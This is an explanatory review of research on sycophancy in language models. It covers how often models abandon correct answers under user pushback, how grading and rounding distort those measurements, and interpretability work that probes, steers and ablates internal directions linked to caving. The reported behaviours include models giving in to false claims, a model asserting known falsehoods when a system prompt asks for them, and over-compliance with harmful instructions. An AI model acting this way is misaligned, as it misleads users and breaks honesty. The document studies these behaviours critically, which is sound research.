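GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 come from the same company and could answer similar shares of the questions correctly, but GPT-4 gave in to user pressure 18 times as often. A measure of knowledge alone could not have predicted this, but testing each model under pressure on a few dozen questions could have, since differences this large show up even in small samples.

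The results for Qwen also depend heavily on the test. Qwen 1.5B caved on 93% of its correct answers in PARROT but on 31% in Aamir and Bin Adil's follow-up. For Qwen 7B the rates were 60% and 18%. In PARROT, the expert named a particular wrong option, and did so before the model had answered. Either difference could make caving more likely, and so could PARROT's harder, multiple-choice questions. We should therefore be wary of quoting a cave rate as a property of the model alone.

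Susceptibility also varied by subject. GPT-4 adopted the expert's false answer on 98% of "global facts" questions but on 43% of those in elementary mathematics. For GPT-5 the figures were 9% and 0%. Qwen 1.5B, by contrast, adopted the false answer on 97% of elementary mathematics questions and was least susceptible in professional medicine (84%). These figures include questions that the models got wrong without the expert's claim. Çelebi and colleagues also wrote a different expert's statement for each subject, so some of the variation may come from the wording.

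The published version of Çelebi and colleagues' study added 100 graduate-level science questions without answer options. On these, GPT-5 adopted the false answer 14% of the time, GPT-4.1 27% and GPT-4 63%. The ranking was the same as on the multiple-choice questions, but the two newer models followed the expert more often. In most of these cases they probably didn't give up a correct answer, since GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 45% to 44% and GPT-5's rose from 58% to 61%.

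*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) used a two-turn test to imitate the feedback an AI agent receives while it works. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They changed their answers on 4% to 11% of reviews when asked to reconsider and on 15.5% to 34% when the user asserted the opposite. After the user's assertion, they went from right to wrong on 13% to 27.5% of all reviews. Dividing by the share each model had first judged correctly gives cave rates from about 23% for GPT-4.1 to 53% for DeepSeek V3.

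These rates are weak evidence about agents or about caving. The models used no tools and did not work on longer tasks. DeepSeek V3 was right on 51.5% of the reviews, so most of its correct answers were probably guesses. A model that is guessing should abandon right and wrong answers about equally often, since the user contradicts both, but V3 reportedly abandoned 53% of its right answers and only 13% of its wrong ones. On average, 19.4% of judgments went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should reduce accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3.

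### Have the newest models improved?

Developers report lower sycophancy in newer models, mostly without publishing a cave rate. On an internal OpenAI test listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, the score fell from 14.5 for GPT-4o to 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. Google said in its announcement that Gemini 3 "shows reduced sycophancy", as quoted in *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026).

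Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although the newer model was slightly more often discouraging or dismissive towards users. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected false premises in questions 77.2% of the time, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), but expert testers found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports scores on the same measure of 76% for Opus 4.6 and 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. These differences are small, and the measure covers false premises in questions rather than users' objections to answers.

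Newer models are not always more honest under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. But the pressure came from system prompts (the background instructions a business gives a chatbot), not from users. The model was asked to assert things it knew to be false, and it complied more often when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm.

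Independent tests suggest that frontier models have improved most at resisting users who only object or state their own opinion. GPT-5 almost never gave in during PARROT, and in Huang and Zhang's tests a contrary opinion never changed Claude Opus 5's answer. But in Jeripity Venkata's experiments, GPT-5.5 abandoned its first answer 84% of the time when told that a new source disagreed, so a single rate for all frontier models would be misleading.

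### How rounding can change an answer

Aamir and Bin Adil also varied how many digits the computer keeps for each number. They ran their experiments in float32, which keeps about seven significant digits. Many operators save memory and time with a 16-bit format, either float16, which keeps about three digits, or bfloat16, which keeps about two to three. In a check on one model, with the same prompts and greedy decoding throughout, float16 gave the same verdict as float32 on 89.6% of conversations, and bfloat16 did so on 88.4%.

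Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token, and the order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software and how many users' requests the server is processing together.

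These rounding errors usually don't change the answer. If Canberra's logit is three higher than Sydney's after the user objects, an error of a few hundredths cannot change which is higher. But suppose the exact logits are 12.01 for Canberra and 12.00 for Sydney. Near 12, bfloat16 can only store multiples of 0.0625, so both logits become 12 and the program breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the token that comes first in its vocabulary. Errors from earlier calculations could also raise Sydney's logit to 12.0625, putting it above Canberra's.

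A longer reply has more opportunities for this to happen. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so a single changed word early on can lead to a different argument and a different conclusion. Suppose that rounding changes one token in a thousand. In a reply of 150 tokens, the limit in Aamir and Bin Adil's experiments, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%. (The rate of one in a thousand is invented, and many changed words would not affect the answer.)

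Greedy decoding is therefore deterministic only if the hardware, software and workload also stay the same. Aamir and Bin Adil found that even within float32, two programs running the same model often produced different greedy replies. Llama 8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations with one program and under 1% with the other. When the logits are nearly tied, the measured values depend on the machine, which is a problem for Zhang and Chen's claim that an error is "mathematically inevitable" once S and I are known.

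A forecaster who knew exactly how this model would behave in float32 would still be wrong about roughly one verdict in ten when an operator ran it in a 16-bit format. That is a large error when always predicting "holds" might be right 80% of the time. After the objection, anyone who can read the logits can see which answers are close enough for rounding to change, but not which way rounding will push them on another machine.

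The figure of one in ten may overstate how much rounding affects the model, because a second language model graded the replies. It could have given different verdicts to two replies that meant nearly the same thing, or even to the same reply graded twice. Aamir and Bin Adil do not report how often it gave the same reply the same verdict. The changed verdicts may also largely cancel out in the overall cave rate. If 60 out of 600 verdicts change and each is equally likely to go either way, the rate will typically move by only about 1.3 percentage points. It could move much further if lower precision made caving more or less likely.

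### Which replies count as caving?

Disagreements about grading can be larger than the effects researchers are trying to measure. The simplest method, searching the reply for the correct answer, misses caving when a model says something like "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", because the correct answer still appears in the text. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first study, this method underestimated caving by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama.

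Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each reply by its final answer. The first attempt recorded 190 replies as correct, 10 as withdrawals and none as incorrect. The grader had worked properly, but the program that read its verdicts searched for the word CORRECT, which also appears in INCORRECT, so it counted both as correct.

For the follow-up, one of the two researchers regraded 200 replies without seeing the verdicts of the grader, Claude. The researcher and Claude agreed on 81% of them. Most often when they disagreed, Claude had marked an answer wrong and the researcher had marked it right, so the published cave rates may be somewhat too high. All 200 replies came from the two models in the first study, so this check provides little evidence about how accurately Claude graded the larger models.

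Some models withdraw a correct answer without giving another. In the first study, Llama 1B did this in 8.2% of conversations and Qwen 1.5B in 1.4%. If withdrawals count as caving, Llama caved in 51.4% of conversations and Qwen in 43.2%. Excluding withdrawals reduces the gap between them to about 1.4 percentage points.

Counting withdrawals as well as caves can reverse a comparison. Suppose that, out of 100 correct answers, bare doubt causes 30 caves and 1 withdrawal, while an emotional appeal causes 20 caves and 20 withdrawals. The emotional appeal makes the model abandon more correct answers (40 against 31), although it produces fewer false ones. In the follow-up, Qwen 1.5B's odds ratio similarly rose from 0.41 when only caves counted to 1.47 when withdrawals counted too. The second ratio is not statistically significant, so the data support the direction of the first ratio better than the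 reverse.

The original sentences produced apparent withdrawals in 0.9% of conversations, while three of the four new sets produced them in 25% to 30%. When Aamir and Bin Adil had these replies graded again, between 50% and 99% of them, depending on the model, rejected the user's premise without giving up the answer. Some of the new wordings left out the request to reconsider, and the models responded to the user's remark instead of the question. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might explain that it had no friends. The change of wording therefore affected how the replies were classified as well as how the models behaved.

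The same problem probably explains an odd result for Qwen 14B. Aamir and Bin Adil report that the emotional appeal and bare doubt "destabilised" nearly equal shares of its answers, 19.5% and 18.8%, although the odds ratio was 0.30. They conclude that overall rates can mislead where comparisons within questions do not. But of the 339 questions, the model caved only to one kind of pressure on 33 and only to the other on 10, so the two cave rates must differ by about 7 points. The nearly equal rates most likely include withdrawals, which the odds ratio leaves out.

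*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scores 8,830 replies from Gemini models on five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific their refusals are, rather than giving yes-or-no verdicts. These scales can distinguish a hedge from a full retraction, but a forecaster still has to decide what score counts as giving in to the user.

### Which of this variation is random?

Models can give inconsistent answers even when nobody disputes them, so some answers would change after any second question. Huang and Zhang subtracted these changes. Aamir and Bin Adil did not control for them, and neither did Jittham, so their cave rates include an unknown amount of ordinary inconsistency. That inconsistency may be partly random and partly a systematic response to small differences between inputs.

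Rounding errors are harder to classify. On a fixed machine with a fixed workload, the same errors recur, so a developer could reproduce every answer. For a user whose request is batched with different traffic each time, the errors are effectively random. The exact wording of an objection is similar because it may determine the answer, but a forecaster does not know it in advance.

The differences between models are systematic. GPT-4 gives in to pressure more than GPT-4.1 across a large set of questions, and the contrast between Qwen and Llama 8B persisted over five wordings. These differences help with prediction only after someone has tested the model in question. Bare doubt is more dangerous than an emotional appeal for Qwen 7B, and a forecast based on that result would rank the two in the wrong order for Llama 8B.

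Grading errors belong to neither category, because they change the recorded outcome but not the model's answer. They can still make a good forecast look poor. Suppose a model caves on 200 of 1,000 answers and holds firm on the other 800, and the grader mislabels a tenth of each group. The records will contain 260 caves, of which 80 are really holds, and 740 holds, of which 20 are really caves. A forecaster who knew every true outcome in advance would score an AUROC of only 0.83 against those records.

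## Can giving way be detected inside the network before the answer is written?

Logits are the last numbers a network computes before it produces a token. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also record the earlier numbers, and several teams have searched these for signs that a model is about to give way.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers (1,536 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B) and passes the list through a stack of layers (28 in that model). Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its values at any point are the model's activations, or state. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, such as the user's objection. A feed-forward network, made up of thousands of units called neurons, then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the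 final token into logits.

### Where an opinion displaces the answer

Wang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies this final conversion to the state at an earlier layer. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped there. They asked seven models exam questions and added an incorrect opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time.

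To follow the answer through the layers, they rescaled the logits of the four options so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1:

score of an option = (its logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

For example, if the logits of A, B, C and D are 1, 5, 3 and 2, then C scores (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead when the prompt left out the user's opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead when the prompt included it. The right answer never built up a strong lead while the opinion was in the prompt, so the opinion seems to have stopped the model from settling on the right answer. Wang and colleagues tested only opinions that came with the question. Pushback may work differently, because it comes after the model has already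 written the right answer.

The logit lens shows when the preference changes but not what causes the change. Activation patching tests the cause by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Copying Llama's activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But these swaps were made at the layer where the two runs differed most, the last of Llama's 32. Any difference between the answers must be present by then, so a swap there will almost certainly change the output and gives little evidence of where the change began.

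### A forecast from before the objection

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the total shows how far the activations lie along it.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested whether a probe could forecast caving from the model's internal state just before it gave its first answer. The models answered four-option questions, received the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and wrote a free reply. Lee then read their final answer from the logits. The forecast covered only questions the model first answered correctly. Lee compared forecasts based on the model's confidence in its first answer alone with forecasts that combined confidence and the probe.

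| Model and longest reply allowed | AUROC of confidence alone | Change when hidden states are added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 96 tokens | 0.747 | +0.057 |
| Qwen3 4B, 1,024 tokens | 0.797 | +0.044 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 256 tokens | 0.754 | +0.052 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 1,024 tokens | 0.777 | −0.013 |

Across all of Lee's runs, including two with Qwen3 8B, confidence alone scored between 0.72 and 0.80. The probe alone never significantly beat it. The last run in the table contained only 58 cases of the model giving way, so it may have been too small to show a gain.

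By a rough calculation, a forecaster that flags the riskiest fifth of answers would catch about 55% of the caves using confidence alone, and about 62% using the hidden states as well. More than half of its flags would still be false alarms. The calculation uses the longer Qwen3 4B run, in which the model caved on 13.6% of its right answers. It assumes that the risk scores of the answers the model abandoned and those it kept follow bell curves of equal width.

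In the same run, Qwen3 4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, not much below the rate for all its right answers. The AUROC was still 0.797, probably because most of its right answers were above 90% and much of the useful information lay in differences within that range, such as between 95% and 99.99%. A cut-off at 90% discards those differences.

This is a forecast because it uses nothing from after the objection, and Lee tested it on questions the probe had not been trained on. But every conversation used the same objection, so the results don't show whether the probe would work when a user words the objection differently.

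### After the objection but before the reply

Aamir and Bin Adil took their reading later, at the last token before the model began its second reply. The prompt already contains the user's objection by then, so a developer cannot use the reading to identify vulnerable answers in advance. The developer could still use it to stop a false reply before the user reads it.

For each question on which the model caved to some challenges and resisted others, the method subtracts the average state before the model holds its answer from the average state before it caves. It then averages these differences across questions. Comparing conversations about the same question keeps the result from simply separating hard questions from easy ones.

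Aamir and Bin Adil's first study shows how easily this method can produce a false finding. They used 52 conversations about 13 questions, and the model caved in half of the conversations. The direction they found separated caves from holds with an AUROC of 0.81. But they had tested it on the same conversations they had used to find it, and with 1,536 numbers per state, some direction will nearly always separate two groups of 26 conversations.

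The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing, when each question was tested using a direction found from the other questions. Whole questions had to be left out because conversations about the same question share most of their text. The inflated score also shrank with more data, from 0.79 with 52 conversations to 0.62 with 355.

They then added two checks. In the first, they shuffled the outcomes among the conversations about each question and repeated the whole analysis, so any resulting AUROC comes from chance or from the method itself. Twenty shuffles in Qwen 1.5B gave an average AUROC of 0.504 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so they set the threshold two standard deviations higher, at 0.574. With the real outcomes, the AUROC was 0.582, barely above the threshold. In Llama 1B, it was 0.548, below that model's threshold of 0.581.

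The other check was a positive control, a test of whether the same analysis finds something it should. They looked for a direction that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one, and found one with an AUROC of 1.000. This shows that their program was working. But the test was easy because the two kinds of prompt contain different text, so it cannot show that the method would find a faint signal.

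The follow-up applied these checks to eight models. Before collecting the data, Aamir and Bin Adil decided that a direction would count as usable only if it scored at least 0.70 and beat the threshold from shuffled labels.

| Model | Questions used | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 |
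| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 |

Only the three models with 7 billion or more parameters had a usable direction. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that such a direction emerges somewhere between 3 and 7 or 8 billion parameters. But only Qwen 7B is well above the threshold. The table gives the score at each model's best layer, and picking the best of many layers favours those that scored well by chance. Lee found that such selection had inflated the probe's score by about 0.02 in an early analysis. Subtracting that much from the scores here would put Llama 8B below the threshold and Qwen 14B exactly on it.

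These scores are not comparable with Lee's, which are higher even though they come from an earlier reading. Lee's forecasts cover all the answers a model got right, including very secure ones, which are easy to rank. Aamir and Bin Adil kept only the questions on which the outcome varied with the challenge.

They also acknowledge a weakness in their design. They used each kind of challenge only once per question, so when a model caved in one trial and held in another on the same question, the challenges were always of different kinds. If a model caves more often after bare doubt than after an emotional appeal, as Qwen 7B does, a direction that only tracks bare doubt will seem to predict caving. There is some sign of this in Qwen 7B, where 57.1% of the attention heads in the first layer exceeded their own thresholds for predicting caving, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the network.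 Heads in the first layer have only just begun to combine words, so they are probably responding to the wording of the challenge.

### Angles between directions

Many claims about a model's internal mechanisms are based on cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Lee compared the model's internal directions for abandoning right answers and for correcting wrong ones, to test whether the same tendency causes both. The directions had a cosine similarity of 0.785, but shuffling the labels still gave values between 0.6 and 0.9, so the high similarity was not good evidence of a shared tendency. The similarity also changed sign between two runs that differed only in their labels, and Lee withdrew the measurement.

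Meaningless labels can produce such high values because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose we record people's height in millimetres and their number of siblings, then divide them into two groups at random. The difference between the groups' averages will be almost entirely in height, and the same will be true if we randomly divide them again. The cosine similarity between the two differences will therefore be close to 1 or −1, depending on which groups are taller.

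Wang and colleagues' explanation of why claimed expertise had no effect also relies on cosine similarity. The average states for users who called themselves beginners, intermediates and experts had similarities of 0.90 to 0.997 with one another, and −0.955 to −0.998 with the average state for users who gave only an opinion. If the team calculated these values after principal component analysis, as it did for a similar comparison, the strongly negative ones are almost guaranteed. That method first subtracts the overall average, so the averages of four groups of equal size must sum to zero, and if three of them point the same way, the fourth must point the opposite way. The three expertise prompts also share a sentence describing the user, which could explain why their states are so alike.

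The "compliance subspace" that Zhang and Chen inferred from an acute angle between two shifts needs the same check against shuffled labels.

Aamir and Bin Adil also used cosine similarity to address the weakness in their design. They calculated a separate direction for each kind of challenge, and all 46 similarities between these directions were positive. They take this as evidence that the main direction does not simply detect the kind of challenge. But the separate directions were not calculated by comparing conversations about the same question, so they could be similar because they all partly reflect which questions were difficult. The main direction removes that influence, so its similarities to the separate directions, which range from 0.28 to 0.81, are better evidence, and comparing them with values from shuffled labels would show how much better.

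### Does changing the state change the answer?

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by changing the state along it. Ablation removes the part of the state that lies along the direction, and steering adds a chosen amount of the direction. For example, if the state is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4) and steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4).

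Aamir and Bin Adil ablated their direction at every layer and repeated the conversations on questions they had not used to find it. Qwen 7B's cave rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so nearly three-quarters of the caving remained. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.8-percentage-point drop was 1.2 to 8.3. The model also became slightly less likely to withdraw an answer without giving another, so it was not just becoming evasive.

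In Llama 8B, ablation changed the cave rate by +1.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +4.8. This rules out a drop as large as Qwen 7B's, at least with the program used for this test, in which Llama was prone to repetitive loops. In Qwen 1.5B, whose direction had failed the 0.70 test, ablation changed the cave rate by −2.1 points.

Aamir and Bin Adil infer that a direction's AUROC indicates whether removing it will affect behaviour. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three models. The interval for the effect in Qwen 1.5B runs from −5.9 to +2.1, so the true effect could be as large as in Qwen 7B. They have not yet removed the direction in Qwen 14B, which would provide a fourth case.

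Removing or adding a random direction is another control, because any disturbance may change some answers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models towards a state associated with not knowing the answer. Among errors where the model had produced the right answer in other samples, this steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3%. A random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, which was more than the steering corrected in two of the three models.

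### Attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They challenged Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA questions and trained probes on the residual stream, the feed-forward networks and each attention head. They then steered the models away from caving by changing the activations of the heads whose probes were most accurate.

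| Cave rate | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads along the probe direction halved Llama's cave rate. Part of this drop isn't specific to that direction, since steering along a random one also lowered the rate by 9 points, though the probe direction lowered it much more. The result for Gemma is weaker than it looks. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, in which case Gemma would have caved on 35 of 86 right answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. On questions from two other datasets, steering the heads lowered the rate by between 0.9 and 7.6 points.

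Aamir and Bin Adil looked for the same kind of signal in the heads of their eight models. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so some will appear to predict caving by luck. To account for this, they recorded the best head's score after each of 200 shuffles. In Qwen 14B, which has 1,920 heads, the best head scored above 0.78 in 5% of shuffles. By this stricter standard, 12 heads in Qwen 7B, 4 in Qwen 14B and 6 in Llama 8B predicted caving better than chance. None did in Llama 3.2 3B, the model whose cave rate Genadi and colleagues had halved.

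The results may disagree because the probes were applied at different points in the exchange. One of Genadi and colleagues' residual-stream probes was 99.6% accurate, but its training examples appear to include the model's second reply. The attention heads they selected also attended mainly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own concession, such as "You are absolutely right". If a probe has access to the concession, it is detecting caving that has already begun, which is easier than predicting it before the reply.

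The interventions differ too. Steering tests whether a direction can change the answer, while ablation tests whether the model normally depends on that direction. Because steering can push a state beyond its normal range, a direction could pass the first test and fail the second. The two teams also used different questions and challenges, and Aamir and Bin Adil say they cannot tell from their data which difference matters.

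Attention patterns do not reliably show which heads matter for sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the head whose removal affected sycophancy most specifically did not stand out on any measure of attention. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used activation patching on individual heads. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the heads that mattered most for sycophancy overlapped with those that mattered most for lying, and the heads' effects on the two behaviours correlated at 0.49 to 0.93.

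*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers a less striking explanation for the shared heads. The researchers had found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads may respond to whether a statement is true, not specifically to the user's opinion.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Similar doubts apply to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim) from genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and from exaggerated praise of the user. The experiments used only facts that a model knew, meaning that it gave the right answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and clearly favoured it over the next-best answer.

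In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, and each direction could be used to detect its own behaviour with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise was separate in almost all layers.

The steering experiments are stronger evidence than the angles. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 points across the layers, and changed the rates of the other two behaviours by an average of about one point or less. On harder questions from TruthfulQA, steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it from 49.8% to 45.3% and left genuine agreement almost unchanged (6.2% before and 6.0% after). Preserving genuine agreement matters to anyone who wants a model that resists false claims but still accepts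 true ones.

How researchers construct the direction seems to matter. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also found that a linear classifier could separate sycophantic from factual agreement. But a single steering direction built from examples of both did not seem to affect one kind of agreement more than the other.

The high AUROCs do not show that sycophantic agreement can be predicted before it happens. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the model's internal state at the end of the finished reply. In Llama 3.3 70B, the average AUROC was 0.98 at that point but only 0.62 two tokens earlier. In their main datasets, the models almost never agreed with a false claim unless steered, which suggests that the researchers supplied the sycophantic replies used to find the direction. If so, the model was processing those replies rather than generating them. The two kinds of agreement also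 differ in whether the final statement is true, so a direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones could separate them just as well.

### Neurons linked to hallucination and compliance

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in individual neurons. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output as the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that reduces most weights to zero, which left less than 0.1% of the neurons. They call these H-Neurons.

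Classifiers using these neurons identified wrong answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, obey harmful instructions and give up correct answers when challenged. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of the truth, and that hallucination is one of its results.

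If so, ordinary and induced hallucinations would have a common cause. In Gemma 3 4B, however, caving to pushback increased at first and then declined as the factor rose. The classifiers also read the tokens of the answer, and their training data contained no pushback, so their accuracy doesn't show whether they can predict caving.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the questions. The evidence that these particular neurons cause hallucination was much weaker. Switching off nine of them in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the neurons produced false answers, accuracy should have increased. (The grading counted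 refusals as wrong, so the model may have lost some points by declining to answer.)

The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and none was selected for all three. Of the 22, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest, and a slightly different sample of questions can change which one it keeps.

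Researchers disagree about how far the classifiers generalise. Cavus and colleagues' trivia classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, however, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found that the average AUROC fell from 0.783 when classifiers were tested on the subject they were trained on to 0.563 when they were tested on a different one. Their six subjects included law, moral reasoning and weaknesses in computer code, which have less in common than Cavus and colleagues' two sets of short factual questions.

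### How much the reply itself decides

A measurement taken before the reply may be limited because the model has yet to work out its answer. Lee replaced the withdrawn cosine similarity with a test relevant to this possible limit. Lee trained a probe on states recorded just after the challenge, using only questions the model had first got wrong, to distinguish the answers it later corrected from those it kept. Lee then used the probe to predict which right answers the model would abandon.

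When the model had at most 96 or 256 tokens for its reply, the probe scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model and layer, and improved on confidence alone in all three models tested. With 1,024 tokens, it scored between 0.41 and 0.60 and did not improve on confidence alone. The model's internal state after the challenge does not depend on the token limit, so the difference must come from what the model writes next.

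Lee's models used greedy decoding, so on a given machine the prompt determined the whole reply. But a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations, which may be too simple to predict the outcome.

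## Can the turning point of a long conversation be calculated?

Lee's probe was least useful when the model was allowed a long reply. A long argument makes prediction even harder, because each answer depends on all the model's earlier replies and the user's objections. Several teams have still tried to calculate when a model that has been answering well will start to answer badly.

### A switch inside one attention head

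*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, deriving an exact formula for when the output of a single attention head switches from good content to bad. In its setup, the switch happens partway through one reply to a harmless prompt, with no pushback from the user.

Their simplified head compares the tokens' lists of numbers, or vectors, using the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. To choose the next token, the head does the following:

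- It takes the dot product of the latest token with every token so far.
- It turns these numbers into weights with softmax.
- It uses the weights to average all the token vectors into one "context vector".
- It outputs the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the context vector.

*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt is A = (0.383, −0.321), the good token is B = (0.820, 0) and the bad token is D = (0.866, 0.500). Each vector also has a third entry, omitted here because it is zero. The relevant dot products are A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710.

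At first the text contains only A, so the context vector is A. Since A·B is larger than A·D, the head outputs B. From then on the latest token is B, so A's weight is proportional to e^0.314, or 1.37, and the weight of each B is proportional to e^0.672, or 1.96. A favours B over D by 0.143. But every B in the text favours D over B, by 0.038. After n copies of B, the head therefore switches to D once

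n × 1.96 × 0.038 > 1.37 × 0.143

which is about n × 0.074 > 0.196. Two copies give 0.148 and three give 0.222, so the head writes B three times and then D. After that it keeps writing D, because D's dot product with itself is larger still. The general formula is

n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) e^(P·B) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B)]

where the sum runs over every token P in the prompt and the result is rounded up. The top line is the prompt's total pull towards B, and the bottom line is the pull towards D that each new B adds. Here the result is 2.65, which rounds up to 3.

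The switch requires B·D to be larger than B·B, which is possible only if D's vector is longer than B's. If all token vectors had the same length, no token's dot product with B could exceed B·B, and this head would never switch away from B once it had started producing it.

Changing the prompt changes n*. If the prompt contains A twice, the top line doubles and the switch comes after six copies of B. Johnson and Huo argue that "please" and "thank you" make no difference, because the vectors of polite words are probably at right angles to both B and D and so add nothing to the sum. (In the later paper they consider a polite word that isn't at right angles, and it creates an additional switch.)

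The formula has no separate term for a user's objection, but we can represent one by putting D in the prompt, as if the user had named the false answer. D contributes (0.710 − 1.000) × e^0.710, or −0.59, to the top line. The total becomes −0.39, and a negative total means the head outputs D immediately. The head only continues with whatever best matches the text so far. It has no knowledge to abandon, so this is only a little like giving in to the user.

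Johnson and Huo say that n* is "hard-wired" from the moment the reply begins. That is correct for this head, because the prompt and the training fix every number in the formula and greedy decoding adds no randomness.

### From one head to real models

The formula is exact because it restates the head's own arithmetic, so its agreement with a simulation of the same head checks the algebra but provides no evidence about chatbots. The simplified head has no learned matrices for comparing tokens, no feed-forward network and no layers above or below it. The 2025 work gives an example from a complete language model, the small and very old GPT-2, which repeated one phrase and then switched to repeating another. Johnson and Huo extrapolate to commercial systems, arguing that the likelihood of a switch will be "very crudely similar" to that in a single head. Their 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, *Simple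 picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad*, also places the mechanism in a single "effective" attention head.

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, February 2026) reports a more systematic test. Johnson and Huo asked each of six models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. To find B and D in a real network, they ran six good phrases and six bad ones through each model and averaged the internal states. They then let the model write one token and used the formula to predict whether bad content would come immediately or later.

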